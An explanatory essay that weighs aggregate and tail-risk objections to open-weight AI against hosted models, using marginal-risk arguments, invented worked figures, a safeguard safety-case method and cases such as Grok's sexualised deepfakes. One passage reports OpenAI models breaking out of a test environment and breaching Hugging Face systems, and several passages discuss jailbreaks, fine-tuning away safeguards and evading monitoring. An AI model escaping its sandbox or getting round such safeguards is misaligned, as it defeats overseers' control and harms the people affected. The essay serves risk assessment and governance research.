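# Do aggregate and tail-risk objections to open-weight AI apply equally to hosted models?

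## What are the objections, and why might they apply to hosted models too?

Developers release large AI models in two main ways, and researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much riskier one is than the other. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or the image generator Stable Diffusion, then run the model on their own machines and modify it. A hosted model stays on servers its provider controls, and people use it through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

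Both open-weight and hosted models usually come with safeguards against harmful use. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and other safeguards, such as filters that scan questions and answers, run outside the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked. The provider of a hosted model can also monitor use, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of these powers because copies run on other people's machines.

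In practice, models don't divide neatly into open-weight and hosted. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann et al., 2025), a survey of the science by 96 experts, distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to releases that include the training data and code. Some providers of hosted models let customers fine-tune them, or train them further on the customers' own examples. Cloud companies also serve open-weight models from their own servers, where they can watch for misuse, although users can avoid this monitoring by downloading the same weights and running them elsewhere.

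Critics of open-weight release make two objections that can hold even if the average record is good. The aggregate-risk objection is that misuse too small to matter for any one user or release becomes large when added up. The tail-risk objection is that a small chance of catastrophe can dominate the expected harm of a release. Defenders reply that the same objections can be made to hosted models.

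### Marginal risk and its baselines

Much of the argument depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond a stated baseline. Bengio and colleagues found a "high-level consensus" that this is the right measure for openness. There is no such consensus on the baseline, which could be at least three things: older technology such as web search, the hosted models already on the market, or the open-weight models already available.

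The choice of baseline can determine how much risk a release appears to add, and different baselines can give different answers that are all correct. Suppose a new open-weight model explains a dangerous laboratory technique better than any website does, about as well as the leading hosted models would if their safeguards failed, and no better than an open-weight model from last year. The release adds risk compared with web search, as much risk as the safeguards were preventing compared with hosted models, and no risk compared with last year's open-weight model.

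Taking hosted models as the baseline also means that any harm they do counts as already present and is subtracted out. An analyst can then examine one open-weight release after another without ever asking whether the hosted releases were acceptable. The defenders' reply is appealing partly because it reintroduces that question.

### Small harms that add up and rare harms that dominate

The first objection concerns the total harm across all users. In a made-up example, a model has 100 million users, one in 100,000 of them uses it for fraud, and each fraudster takes $1,000 that they could not otherwise have taken. The harm averages one cent per user but totals $1 million.

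Harm can also add up over releases. The best-known statement of this worry is the "boiling frog" scenario described by Bengio and colleagues. If evaluators compare each new model only with what already exists, every step looks minor, but "layering minor marginal risk upon minor marginal risk" may end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. For example, thirty-five releases, each 2 per cent riskier than the one before, would roughly double the risk. Bengio and colleagues propose setting a tolerable level of risk first and judging every release against it. They add that stronger defences in society could keep marginal risk low while capabilities grow.

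The passage is in a chapter on open-weight models, but its reasoning applies to any "incremental improvement in model capability". If each hosted model is compared with its predecessor, a series of them could gradually exceed the tolerable level in the same way, unless a provider brought the baseline back down by withdrawing a model.

The tail-risk objection would apply to a release that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping somebody start an epidemic that kills ten million people, and no other ill effect. Bengio and colleagues define risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The expected toll here is 10,000 deaths, but 999 times in 1,000 a later review would find that nobody had died. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of advanced open-weight models, says the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence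 of safety". This slightly overstates the point, since an uneventful record is some evidence of safety. But when the feared event is this rare, the evidence is very weak, because the record would look almost the same whether or not the danger was real.

Another weakness of the objection is that nobody has measured the one-in-a-thousand chance used in the example. If the chance were one in ten million, the expected toll would fall to one death. The calculation also doesn't depend on who holds the weights, so it can be applied to hosted models too.

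### The parity reply

Set out step by step, the defenders' answer runs as follows:

1. Hosted models have many users, so small harms add up there as well.
2. Users can jailbreak hosted models, so safeguards do not reliably stop a determined misuser.
3. A single success can be catastrophic, whichever kind of model supplied the help.
4. Therefore neither objection singles out open-weight release.

The second premise has good support. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (Bengio et al., 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

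The strong form of the parity reply is that open-weight and hosted releases are equally risky. Its premises establish only that hosted release carries some aggregate risk and some tail risk, and two real risks can differ in size by a factor of a hundred. To conclude that the risks are equal, a defender also needs the demanding empirical premise that the things a hosted provider can do and an open-weight developer cannot do make no difference to expected harm.

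The weak form of the reply is only that nobody should assume hosted release is safer without checking how well its safeguards work. That conclusion follows, but hosted release could still turn out to be much safer.

Public versions of the reply tend to be weak, even where the rhetoric around them suggests more. Two statements from 2026, for example, stop short of claiming equal risk. In July, a group of technology companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on open models. The programmer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe" and that outsiders may be unable to detect a breach, misuse or failure. A few days later, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the chip maker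 Nvidia conceded that people can misuse open models and strip their safeguards, but maintained that such risks "are not unique to open systems".

### What Kapoor and Bommasani claim

The most careful academic source for the reply is Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Its 25 authors came mostly from universities and civil society, with a few from Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or distribute open models. They describe five properties that set open models apart:

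- More people can get access, although running a large model still takes money and expertise.
- Users can customise the model more deeply, which includes fine-tuning away its safety training.
- Users can run and adapt it on their own hardware, so a hospital or a bank need not send its data to the developer.
- The developer cannot rescind access once the weights are out. It can ask websites to stop distributing them, but existing copies remain.
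- The developer cannot monitor or moderate use by default, though it may be able to arrange some monitoring with companies that serve the model from the cloud.

Customisation, irrevocability and the loss of monitoring all bear on misuse, so the paper starts from the view that the two kinds of release differ in ways that could matter. To find out whether they do matter for a given threat, Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step analysis. They work it through for sexual images of real people that someone has altered or generated without the subject's consent:

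1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out. Here the perpetrators are mostly individuals or online groups who target acquaintances and public figures.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Abusers had long used Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Establish the existing defences. Platforms can remove such images, and a nonprofit coordinates takedowns across them.
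4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Abusers can fine-tune an open model to depict one particular person, and once they share the result, people with no skill can use it.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. The models run on a phone or a laptop, so keeping them out of circulation is generally not feasible, while action against purpose-built versions and against distribution of the images is.
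6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models had robust safeguards, people would go on misusing those already released.

The fourth step states the weak form of the parity reply almost word for word. The authors write that an analyst who compares open release with a more restricted one, such as access through an API, must also examine the restricted model's defences. They say this because API safeguards are fallible, and analysts should not assume that closed releases are "intrinsically more safe".

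Their own findings show that they don't hold the strong form. They conclude that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" for non-consensual sexual imagery, partly because developers of closed image generators can enforce guardrails, whereas users of open ones easily get round them. For software attacks, they rate the marginal risk of open models in automated vulnerability detection as low. They grant that providers can monitor closed models better, but doubt that monitoring would pick out attackers, since defenders looking for flaws in software make much the same requests. The low rating dates from February 2024 and should not be treated as current. In July 2026, as Axios reported, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models. Those models were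 closed, so the incident supports the weak form, but it doesn't show which kind of release is worse.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They are explicit that this is a finding about evidence, though people sometimes cite it as a finding that open models are safe. The six studies do not demonstrate added risk on their own, but the gaps do not make them wrong.

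They concede three limits to the framework. It offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or to account for what is lost by holding a model back, so it isn't enough on its own to settle whether to release. It covers known threats but not unknown ones, which is a serious gap if most of the expected harm lies in the tail. It can also be used to identify where developers, social media companies and others would need to act together, but it doesn't get them to do so. For the aggregate-risk objection, there is also the difficulty Bengio and colleagues raised, that even a thorough analysis of marginal risk needs a fixed level of tolerable risk to compare its results with.

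### Amodei's case for a difference

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models, declined to sign the industry letter. He gave his reasons on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), arguing that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks than closed ones because developers find it very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them after release. Anyone defending the strong form of the parity reply has to explain away these differences.

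Sources with less at stake in selling hosted models describe the same differences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks spread irreversibly and users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. Tse, Galeev and colleagues go further in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) and recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Their recommendation is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the work, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models. They admit that the contrast is "less clean in practice", partly because hosted models that customers can fine-tune may also lose their guardrails.

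Amodei's position is narrower than his opponents suggested. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He ranks misuse of open-weight models second among his worries, behind authoritarian governments building stronger AI than the United States. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to determine whether open models pose more risk. Like Amodei, Kapoor and colleagues would not decide that question in advance.

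Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely as not to favour attackers over defenders in some fields. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with common materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. This is a version of the tail-risk objection that explains how the harm could happen. It is still a conjecture, as he acknowledges by asking for tests.

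The tests would have to cover more than capability, because the same weights will get the same score on a virology exam whether they run on the provider's servers or a stranger's laptop. Tse and colleagues therefore propose to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced misuser could extract from it through fine-tuning, and a hosted model by what it does as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place. The two could score very differently under such a test, but a better score for the hosted model would be justified only if the refusals and monitoring worked.

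### Who gains from which answer

Both camps in the 2026 dispute had a financial stake in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold, and both were preparing to go public. Cheap open models threaten their margins. Nvidia gains from any model that creates demand for chips, as Axios pointed out. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* linked Microsoft's advocacy to its cloud business. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

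Companies' positions do not always match their commercial interests. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed within days, and Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his aim.

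None of this affects whether the arguments are sound, but it is a reason to give little weight to either side's assurances about its own products and to look instead at what the controls on hosted models do. Refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans and withdrawal of the model might each stop a misuser who would otherwise have succeeded, or might do nothing because the misuser gets past them or moves to another model. The comparison with open-weight release depends on which of these controls change the expected harm.

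## How can the risks of the two kinds of release be compared?

Each control acts at a different point between someone's intention to do harm and the harm itself. A short formula shows where, and its terms are the same for both kinds of release:

*successful misuses per year = users × share who intend harm × share who get harmful help × share not stopped in time*

Each share counts only the people who remain after the previous step. The last, for example, is the share of people given harmful help who then use it without being stopped. Refusals and filters lower the share who get help, while monitoring and account bans lower the share who go on to use it. The aggregate-risk objection is about total harm, which is the number of misuses per year times the average harm of each times the number of years the model stays available. Withdrawing the model shortens that period.

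The tail-risk objection needs a different calculation. Suppose each successful misuse has the same small probability p of causing a catastrophe, regardless of what happens in the others. The chance that a single misuse passes without catastrophe is 1 − p, so the chance that n of them all do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

When n × p is well below one, the result is very close to n × p, so doubling the number of misuses roughly doubles the chance.

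Both calculations resemble published ones. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the tail formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last once many people could each end it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

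Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by getting round a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight one, so their results can't settle the comparison between hosted and open-weight models. They did find that experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. This is a reason to be cautious about the formula above, which starts from a number of people and a guess about their intentions. Murray and colleagues also advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

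### An invented example

All figures in this example are fictional. A hosted model has 1 billion users, an open-weight model has 100 million, and 1 in 100,000 users of each intends harm. The hosted model gives harmful help to 10 per cent of those people, and the provider stops half of those it helps in time. The open-weight model gives harmful help to all of them, and nobody stops them. The probability p is 1 in 100,000.

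| | Hosted | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 100 million |
| People who intend harm | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| People who get harmful help | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful misuses per year | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe per year | 0.5% | 1.0% |

If an ordinary misuse costs its victims $10,000, the yearly total is $5 million for the hosted model and $10 million for the open-weight one. For tail risk, Sotos estimates the number of years until a catastrophe becomes as likely as not by dividing about 0.7 by the yearly chance. This gives roughly 140 years for the hosted model and 70 for the open-weight one.

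The open-weight model is twice as risky in total, but twenty times as risky per would-be misuser, because someone who intends harm succeeds 5 per cent of the time on the hosted model and every time on the open-weight model. The totals are closer because the hosted model has ten times as many users. An analyst comparing two existing products should look at the totals, but a developer deciding how to release one particular model should pay more attention to the twentyfold difference, since the same people might want to misuse it either way.

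The gap can widen if open weights stay in use longer than the hosted model. If the provider withdraws the hosted model after two years, while people go on using the open weights at the same rate for five, the totals become 1,000 misuses for the hosted model and 5,000 for the open weights. The chances of catastrophe over those periods are about 1 per cent and 4.9 per cent. Use of an old model would probably fall as better ones appeared, so assuming five full years of constant use may overstate the difference.

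Any one of these changes would bring the two yearly totals level again:

- The hosted model has 2 billion users.
- Would-be misusers get help from the hosted model 20 per cent of the time.
- The provider catches nobody in time.
- People who intend harm are twice as common among the hosted model's users.

None of these is far-fetched. If the hosted safeguards failed half the time, as the Second Key Update reported for sophisticated attackers given ten attempts, the hosted model would produce 2,500 misuses and be the riskier of the two, though most misusers are presumably less skilled than those attackers. The comparison could also shift in the other direction, because people who intend harm may prefer a model that nobody monitors. If 1 in 10,000 of the open-weight model's users intended harm, it would produce 10,000 misuses.

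In general, the totals match when the hosted model has N times as many would-be misusers and its controls divide their success rate by N. Here the controls cut the success rate twentyfold, but the hosted model has only ten times as many would-be misusers. The strong form of the parity reply could be true of a particular pair of models, but that would be something of a coincidence, because nothing in the formula makes the totals tend to match.

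### When blocked misusers can switch

People whom the hosted provider blocks can try the open-weight model instead, which the example has so far ignored. Of the 10,000 people who intended harm on the hosted model, 9,500 failed. If 30 per cent of those, or 2,850 people, switch and succeed, the total rises to 4,350, including the 500 who succeeded on the hosted model and the 1,000 who used the open-weight model from the start.

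If the open-weight model is removed and its 1,000 would-be misusers try the hosted model instead, 5 per cent of them succeed, which adds 50 misuses to the hosted model's existing 500, for a total of 550. If the hosted model is removed instead and 30 per cent of its 10,000 would-be misusers turn to the open-weight model, they add 3,000 misuses to the existing 1,000, for a total of 4,000.

| Models available | Successful misuses per year | Chance of at least one catastrophe per year |
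|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | 550 | 0.5% |
| Open-weight only | 4,000 | 3.9% |
| Both | 4,350 | 4.3% |

Displacement changes the comparison a good deal. Counted separately, the open-weight model has twice as many misuses as the hosted one. But adding the open-weight model to a world that already has the hosted one causes 3,800 extra misuses, while adding the hosted model to a world that already has the open-weight one causes 350. The difference arises because people move only from the hosted model, whose provider turns many misusers away, to the open-weight model, which turns nobody away.

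Defenders of open release can also use these numbers, because hosted safeguards prevent less misuse once an open-weight model is available. The safeguards prevent 10,450 of a possible 11,000 misuses when there is no open-weight model and 6,650 when there is one, and they would prevent none if every blocked misuser switched to it. A second open-weight model with the same abilities would also add very little misuse, since anyone who wanted to switch could already do so. Both points depend on the share of blocked misusers who switch, and the 30 per cent used here is fictional, like the other figures.

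### Failures that happen together

In the example, 10 per cent of would-be misusers get help, as if each had a separate one-in-ten chance. But somebody may find a jailbreak that works for everybody and publish it.

Suppose that a reusable jailbreak gives everyone access in one year out of ten, and nobody gets through in the other nine. The average is still 500 misuses a year, but all 5,000 now happen in the bad year. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe barely changes, from 0.50 per cent to 0.49 per cent. But the chance of two or more catastrophes in the same year rises from roughly 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 8,000, and ordinary harm in the bad year costs $50 million instead of $5 million. Police forces, hospitals and other defenders who could cope with a steady 500 cases a year might not cope with 5,000 at once, and the harm per misuse would then rise too.

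The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about the same for separate failures and the shared jailbreak only because p is so small. If p were 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 39 per cent with separate failures and about 10 per cent with the shared jailbreak. The expected number of catastrophes would still be the same, but the shared jailbreak would concentrate them in fewer years.

Safeguards can also fail together for a single user. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten layers of protection that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the layers always fail in the same circumstances, they fail together 10 per cent of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai were writing about techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, but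 the same arithmetic applies to misuse filters.

The invented hosted model relies on two layers of protection. Refusals and filters stop 90 per cent of misusers, and monitoring stops half of those who remain. But a provider might have measured the monitoring on misusers in general. If the people who can jailbreak the model also know how to avoid notice, monitoring may catch none of them, which would raise the hosted total to 1,000, the same as for the open-weight model. Monitoring could also catch more than half, because repeated jailbreak attempts may draw a reviewer's attention. A provider that wants to multiply the two figures has to measure monitoring on people who have already beaten the filters.

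### Why a single value of p misleads

The tail formula uses the same p for every successful misuser, although misusers differ greatly in what they can do with an AI's help. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of them are skilled, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the rest have no chance. The average p is still 1 in 100,000.

For the open-weight model this makes almost no difference. Everyone who tries to misuse it succeeds, including 10 skilled people, and the chance of catastrophe remains about 1 per cent. For the hosted model, the chance depends on whom the safeguards stop. There are 100 skilled people among its 10,000 would-be misusers. If all 100 are among the 500 who get through, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 per cent. If all 100 are among the 9,500 who fail, perhaps because they won't risk leaving records with a provider, it is zero. There are 500 misuses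 in both cases, so knowing only how many attempts a provider blocks is very little help in estimating the tail risk.

Probably the best argument for the parity reply is that safeguards that mostly stop clumsy people could reduce everyday harm a lot and catastrophic risk hardly at all. But p in the formula should be the extra chance of catastrophe that the AI adds, and an expert who could have managed without the AI may gain little from it.

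Research on actual attackers doesn't show a simple pattern. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends estimating the gain separately for different kinds of actor. Lone actors mainly get information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack expertise and struggle with the physical work. Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment. Insiders can bypass verification and monitoring. States may gain less in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. In the cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues placed attackers in tiers from amateurs to the most capable state agencies, and found that AI did not consistently favour either end. That finding is tentative because they relied on estimates generated by language models for eight of their nine scenarios.

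Developers can't assign different values of p until they say whom they are worried about, and many have not. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, examined the safety policies of twelve developers. One policy specified an attacker's education, budget and time. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and some described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly published nothing of the kind, although they have the least chance to correct a wrong guess after release. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

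Uncertainty about p has a different effect from variation in p between people. If all misusers are alike, and there is a 1 per cent chance that p is 1 in 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance that it is zero, the average is again 1 in 100,000. The hosted model's 500 misuses now carry a 0.4 per cent chance of catastrophe and the open-weight model's 1,000 carry a 0.6 per cent chance. The gap is narrower than before because, if p is high, the first 500 misuses may already be enough to cause a catastrophe, so another 500 add less risk. Sotos writes that spreading p around a fixed average shortens a civilisation's expected survival. That is true when p differs between independent actors, but uncertainty about a p that they all share lengthens it.

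Nobody has measured p, but some researchers have asked experts to estimate the overall chance of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, whose median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 per cent a year. Their median estimate rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if the most advanced models also had to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

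The specialists thought such measures could work, but they judged them as a package, so the drop can't be attributed to closed weights alone. Much of it may come from the DNA screening, which would also hinder users of open-weight models. The estimates are also outdated. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

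### From a misuser's delay to estimated risk

The invented example assumes that each misuser either gets past the safeguards or doesn't, but in practice safeguards often only delay a misuser. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a provider could convert that delay into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's case concerns an imaginary developer whose hosted assistant, without safeguards, could give real help with large-scale harm. The misusers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

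The procedure has five steps:

1. Specialists draw up a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team, people whom the developer pays to defeat its safeguards, tries to get those requests answered. The developer records how many answers each member obtains and how long it takes.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Red-team members keep their accounts, but whenever the system would have banned them they incur a time penalty, which the developer bases on how long a separate team needed to get around identity checks.
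4. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent, first without the assistant and then, using tests of its capabilities, with an unprotected version of it.
5. The developer moves the curve for the unprotected assistant later by the time that evasion takes, and combines the result with an estimate of how long novices are willing to persist.

In symbols, the yearly risk is

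*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how the time that people invest is distributed. The integral is just the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Safeguards act on p(t). If a novice with an unprotected assistant would have made a certain number of requests by time t, and evading the safeguards for that many requests takes time E, the novice reaches the same chance of success at t + E. The assistant's contribution, which the authors call its uplift, is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

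Suppose, again with fictional figures, that a novice needs 60 days with an unprotected assistant to reach a 5 per cent chance of success, and that the safeguards add 40 days. If 30 per cent of novices would persist for 60 days but only 10 per cent for 100, the safeguards cut the number who reach that 5 per cent chance by two-thirds, even if every safeguard can be broken.

The same method can show how quickly a provider must react when a safeguard fails. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, which makes the protected assistant as useful to a misuser as the unprotected one. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable level because misuse attempts take so long. They assume the developer can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, a figure they call arbitrary. If the harm took only a few days to carry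 out, a one-month response would be far too slow.

The three-month figure comes from a hypothetical example, not an evaluation of a real product, and the authors describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The number of attempts, the damage and the persistence of novices come from expert judgement. Red-team testing gives better evidence about evasion time, provided that the testers are at least as skilled and motivated as real misusers. The risk calculation also assumes a fixed number of independent attempts per year, and the simulation assumes that a published jailbreak attracts no additional attempts, which seems optimistic. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that helped to develop the method, calls it one possible path among others.

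Clymer and colleagues restrict their case to assistants reached through an API. With an open-weight model, someone who has removed the safeguards once doesn't have to evade them again for each request, so the safeguards delay them only at the start. The developer can't add to that delay with bans, and doesn't have a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Measures outside the AI, such as hardening critical infrastructure, would still help, because they reduce the damage or the chance of success whichever kind of model the misuser has.

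Displacement causes more trouble for the method. Uplift is measured against a world without the assistant, which may contain an equally capable open-weight model. A novice using that model would do as well as one using the hosted assistant without safeguards, so the assistant's uplift would be zero or less even if its safeguards had failed completely. A provider could avoid this misleading result by calculating uplift both with and without the open-weight model in the comparison and publishing both figures.

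## How much harm comes through hosted models?

In the invented example, the hosted model had ten times as many users as the open-weight one. Nobody knows the real ratio, because open-weight developers can't count their users. In late September 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* in The Free Press Journal. If one in a million of them did serious harm with the model's help each year, there would be 1,200 cases a year.

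### Measuring open-weight use

The nearest equivalent for open-weight models is a count of downloads. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, gives 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family, which overtook Meta's Llama (476 million) in February 2026. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that Chinese models had passed American ones in downloads by August 2025. Downloads are useful for such comparisons but are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because an automated system may download the same file thousands of times and a single download can serve an app with a million users.

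A more widely quoted figure comes from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. According to its 2026 report on open-source AI, open models account for "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" and 4 per cent of the revenue. In Krikorian (2026), *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer stretched this slightly to "about a third of the world's AI work". Mozilla also signed the July letter in favour of open models.

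The data are much narrower than the claim. According to Carey, Mozilla used a survey of developers and a dataset from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) describes the one-third figure as a share of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and companies count tokens to measure how much text a model reads and writes.

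The dataset comes from *State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens and found that open-weight models had reached about a third of OpenRouter's volume by late 2025. They warn that their data leave out much business use and all models that people run on their own machines. The data also leave out everything people type into ChatGPT's own app.

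The omission of private use from OpenRouter's data matters most for the dispute over misuse. Critics of open-weight release worry about people who run models privately, where nobody can monitor them, and OpenRouter has no record of that use. The open-weight use it does record takes place on hosting companies' servers, where monitoring is at least possible.

Token share is also a poor guide to the share of users, since a program that writes code all day can use far more text than someone who asks for a recipe. Even on OpenRouter, the share held by open-weight models depends on the date and on whether it is measured in tokens or dollars. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites an estimate by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues that open-weight models handled about 48 per cent of tokens, but adds that they earned only about 15 per cent of revenue. NeuronFeed, a less authoritative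 source, reports that their share of tokens has since passed half.

OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates its traffic in mid-2026 at about 250 trillion tokens a month. Earlier that year, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 650 trillion a month. So even if every token on OpenRouter had come from an open-weight model, OpenAI's API alone would have handled more than twice as many.

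These figures don't show how many people use open-weight models, but they make it very likely that many more people use hosted models than run open weights themselves. The comparison is less clear if open-weight users also include people who use an open-weight model through a company's app.

### Three million images in eleven days

One of the largest known cases of aggregate harm came through a hosted product. Over eleven days from 29 December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted more than 4.6 million images on the social network X after users asked it to create or alter pictures. About 3 million were sexualized deepfakes, according to *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (MLex, 2026). The estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, which classified a random sample of 20,000 images with the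 help of AI.

CCDH counted 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65 per cent of the sample, which implies about 3 million sexualised images among all 4.6 million, or 190 a minute. The group also estimated that 23,000 of these showed children. This figure is less precise because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Even if the software classified every image correctly, sampling error could put the true number anywhere between roughly 18,500 and 27,500.

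The content of the images raises more doubt about the total than the sampling does. CCDH counted images of people in sexual positions, people in underwear or swimwear, and bodily fluids, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. It did not examine the users' requests, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The total therefore includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of people who don't exist, so it isn't a count of victims. If only one image in ten showed a real person who had not agreed to it, that would still be 300,000 images in eleven days.

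Users of a popular social network made the requests, and they needed no technical skill. The Daily Aus reports that Musk joined in by reposting generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to restrict access. On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, which Engadget dismissed as turning the problem into a premium feature. Five days later X placed restrictions on using Grok to undress real people. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* adds that the companies blocked the feature where it was illegal.

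Kapoor and colleagues had judged that open models add considerable risk of this kind of abuse, partly because developers of closed image generators can enforce guardrails. xAI could have restricted such requests to Grok all along, but did so only after the images had spread. Hosting a model provides no safety benefit if the provider leaves its controls off, and building the model into a social network may make the harm worse, since anyone can generate an image and publish it in one step.

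The Grok case does not show that hosted image generators do more of this harm than open ones. CCDH could estimate Grok's output because Grok posted it in public. When people run an open-weight generator at home, most of the results stay private, and there is no estimate comparable to the 3 million for Grok. xAI could also change Grok for all its users at once.

Better filters would reduce the problem, but at high volume even rare failures would let through many abusive images. The Free Press Journal reports that ChatGPT's users create 1.5 billion images a week. If one in 10,000 of those were abusive and got past the filters, that would be 150,000 abusive images a week.

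### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

Users themselves can also come to harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder applied these rates to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time and got 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The same rates among 1.2 billion users would give 1.8 million and 840,000, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the rates have changed. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

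Both rates are uncertain because the signs are so rare. OpenAI warns that a system sensitive enough to find most of these conversations will also wrongly flag some others. Suppose that 5 users in 10,000 have such a conversation, and that the system finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 of the rest. It will flag about 15 users in 10,000, or 0.15 per cent, and about two-thirds of those flags will be mistakes.

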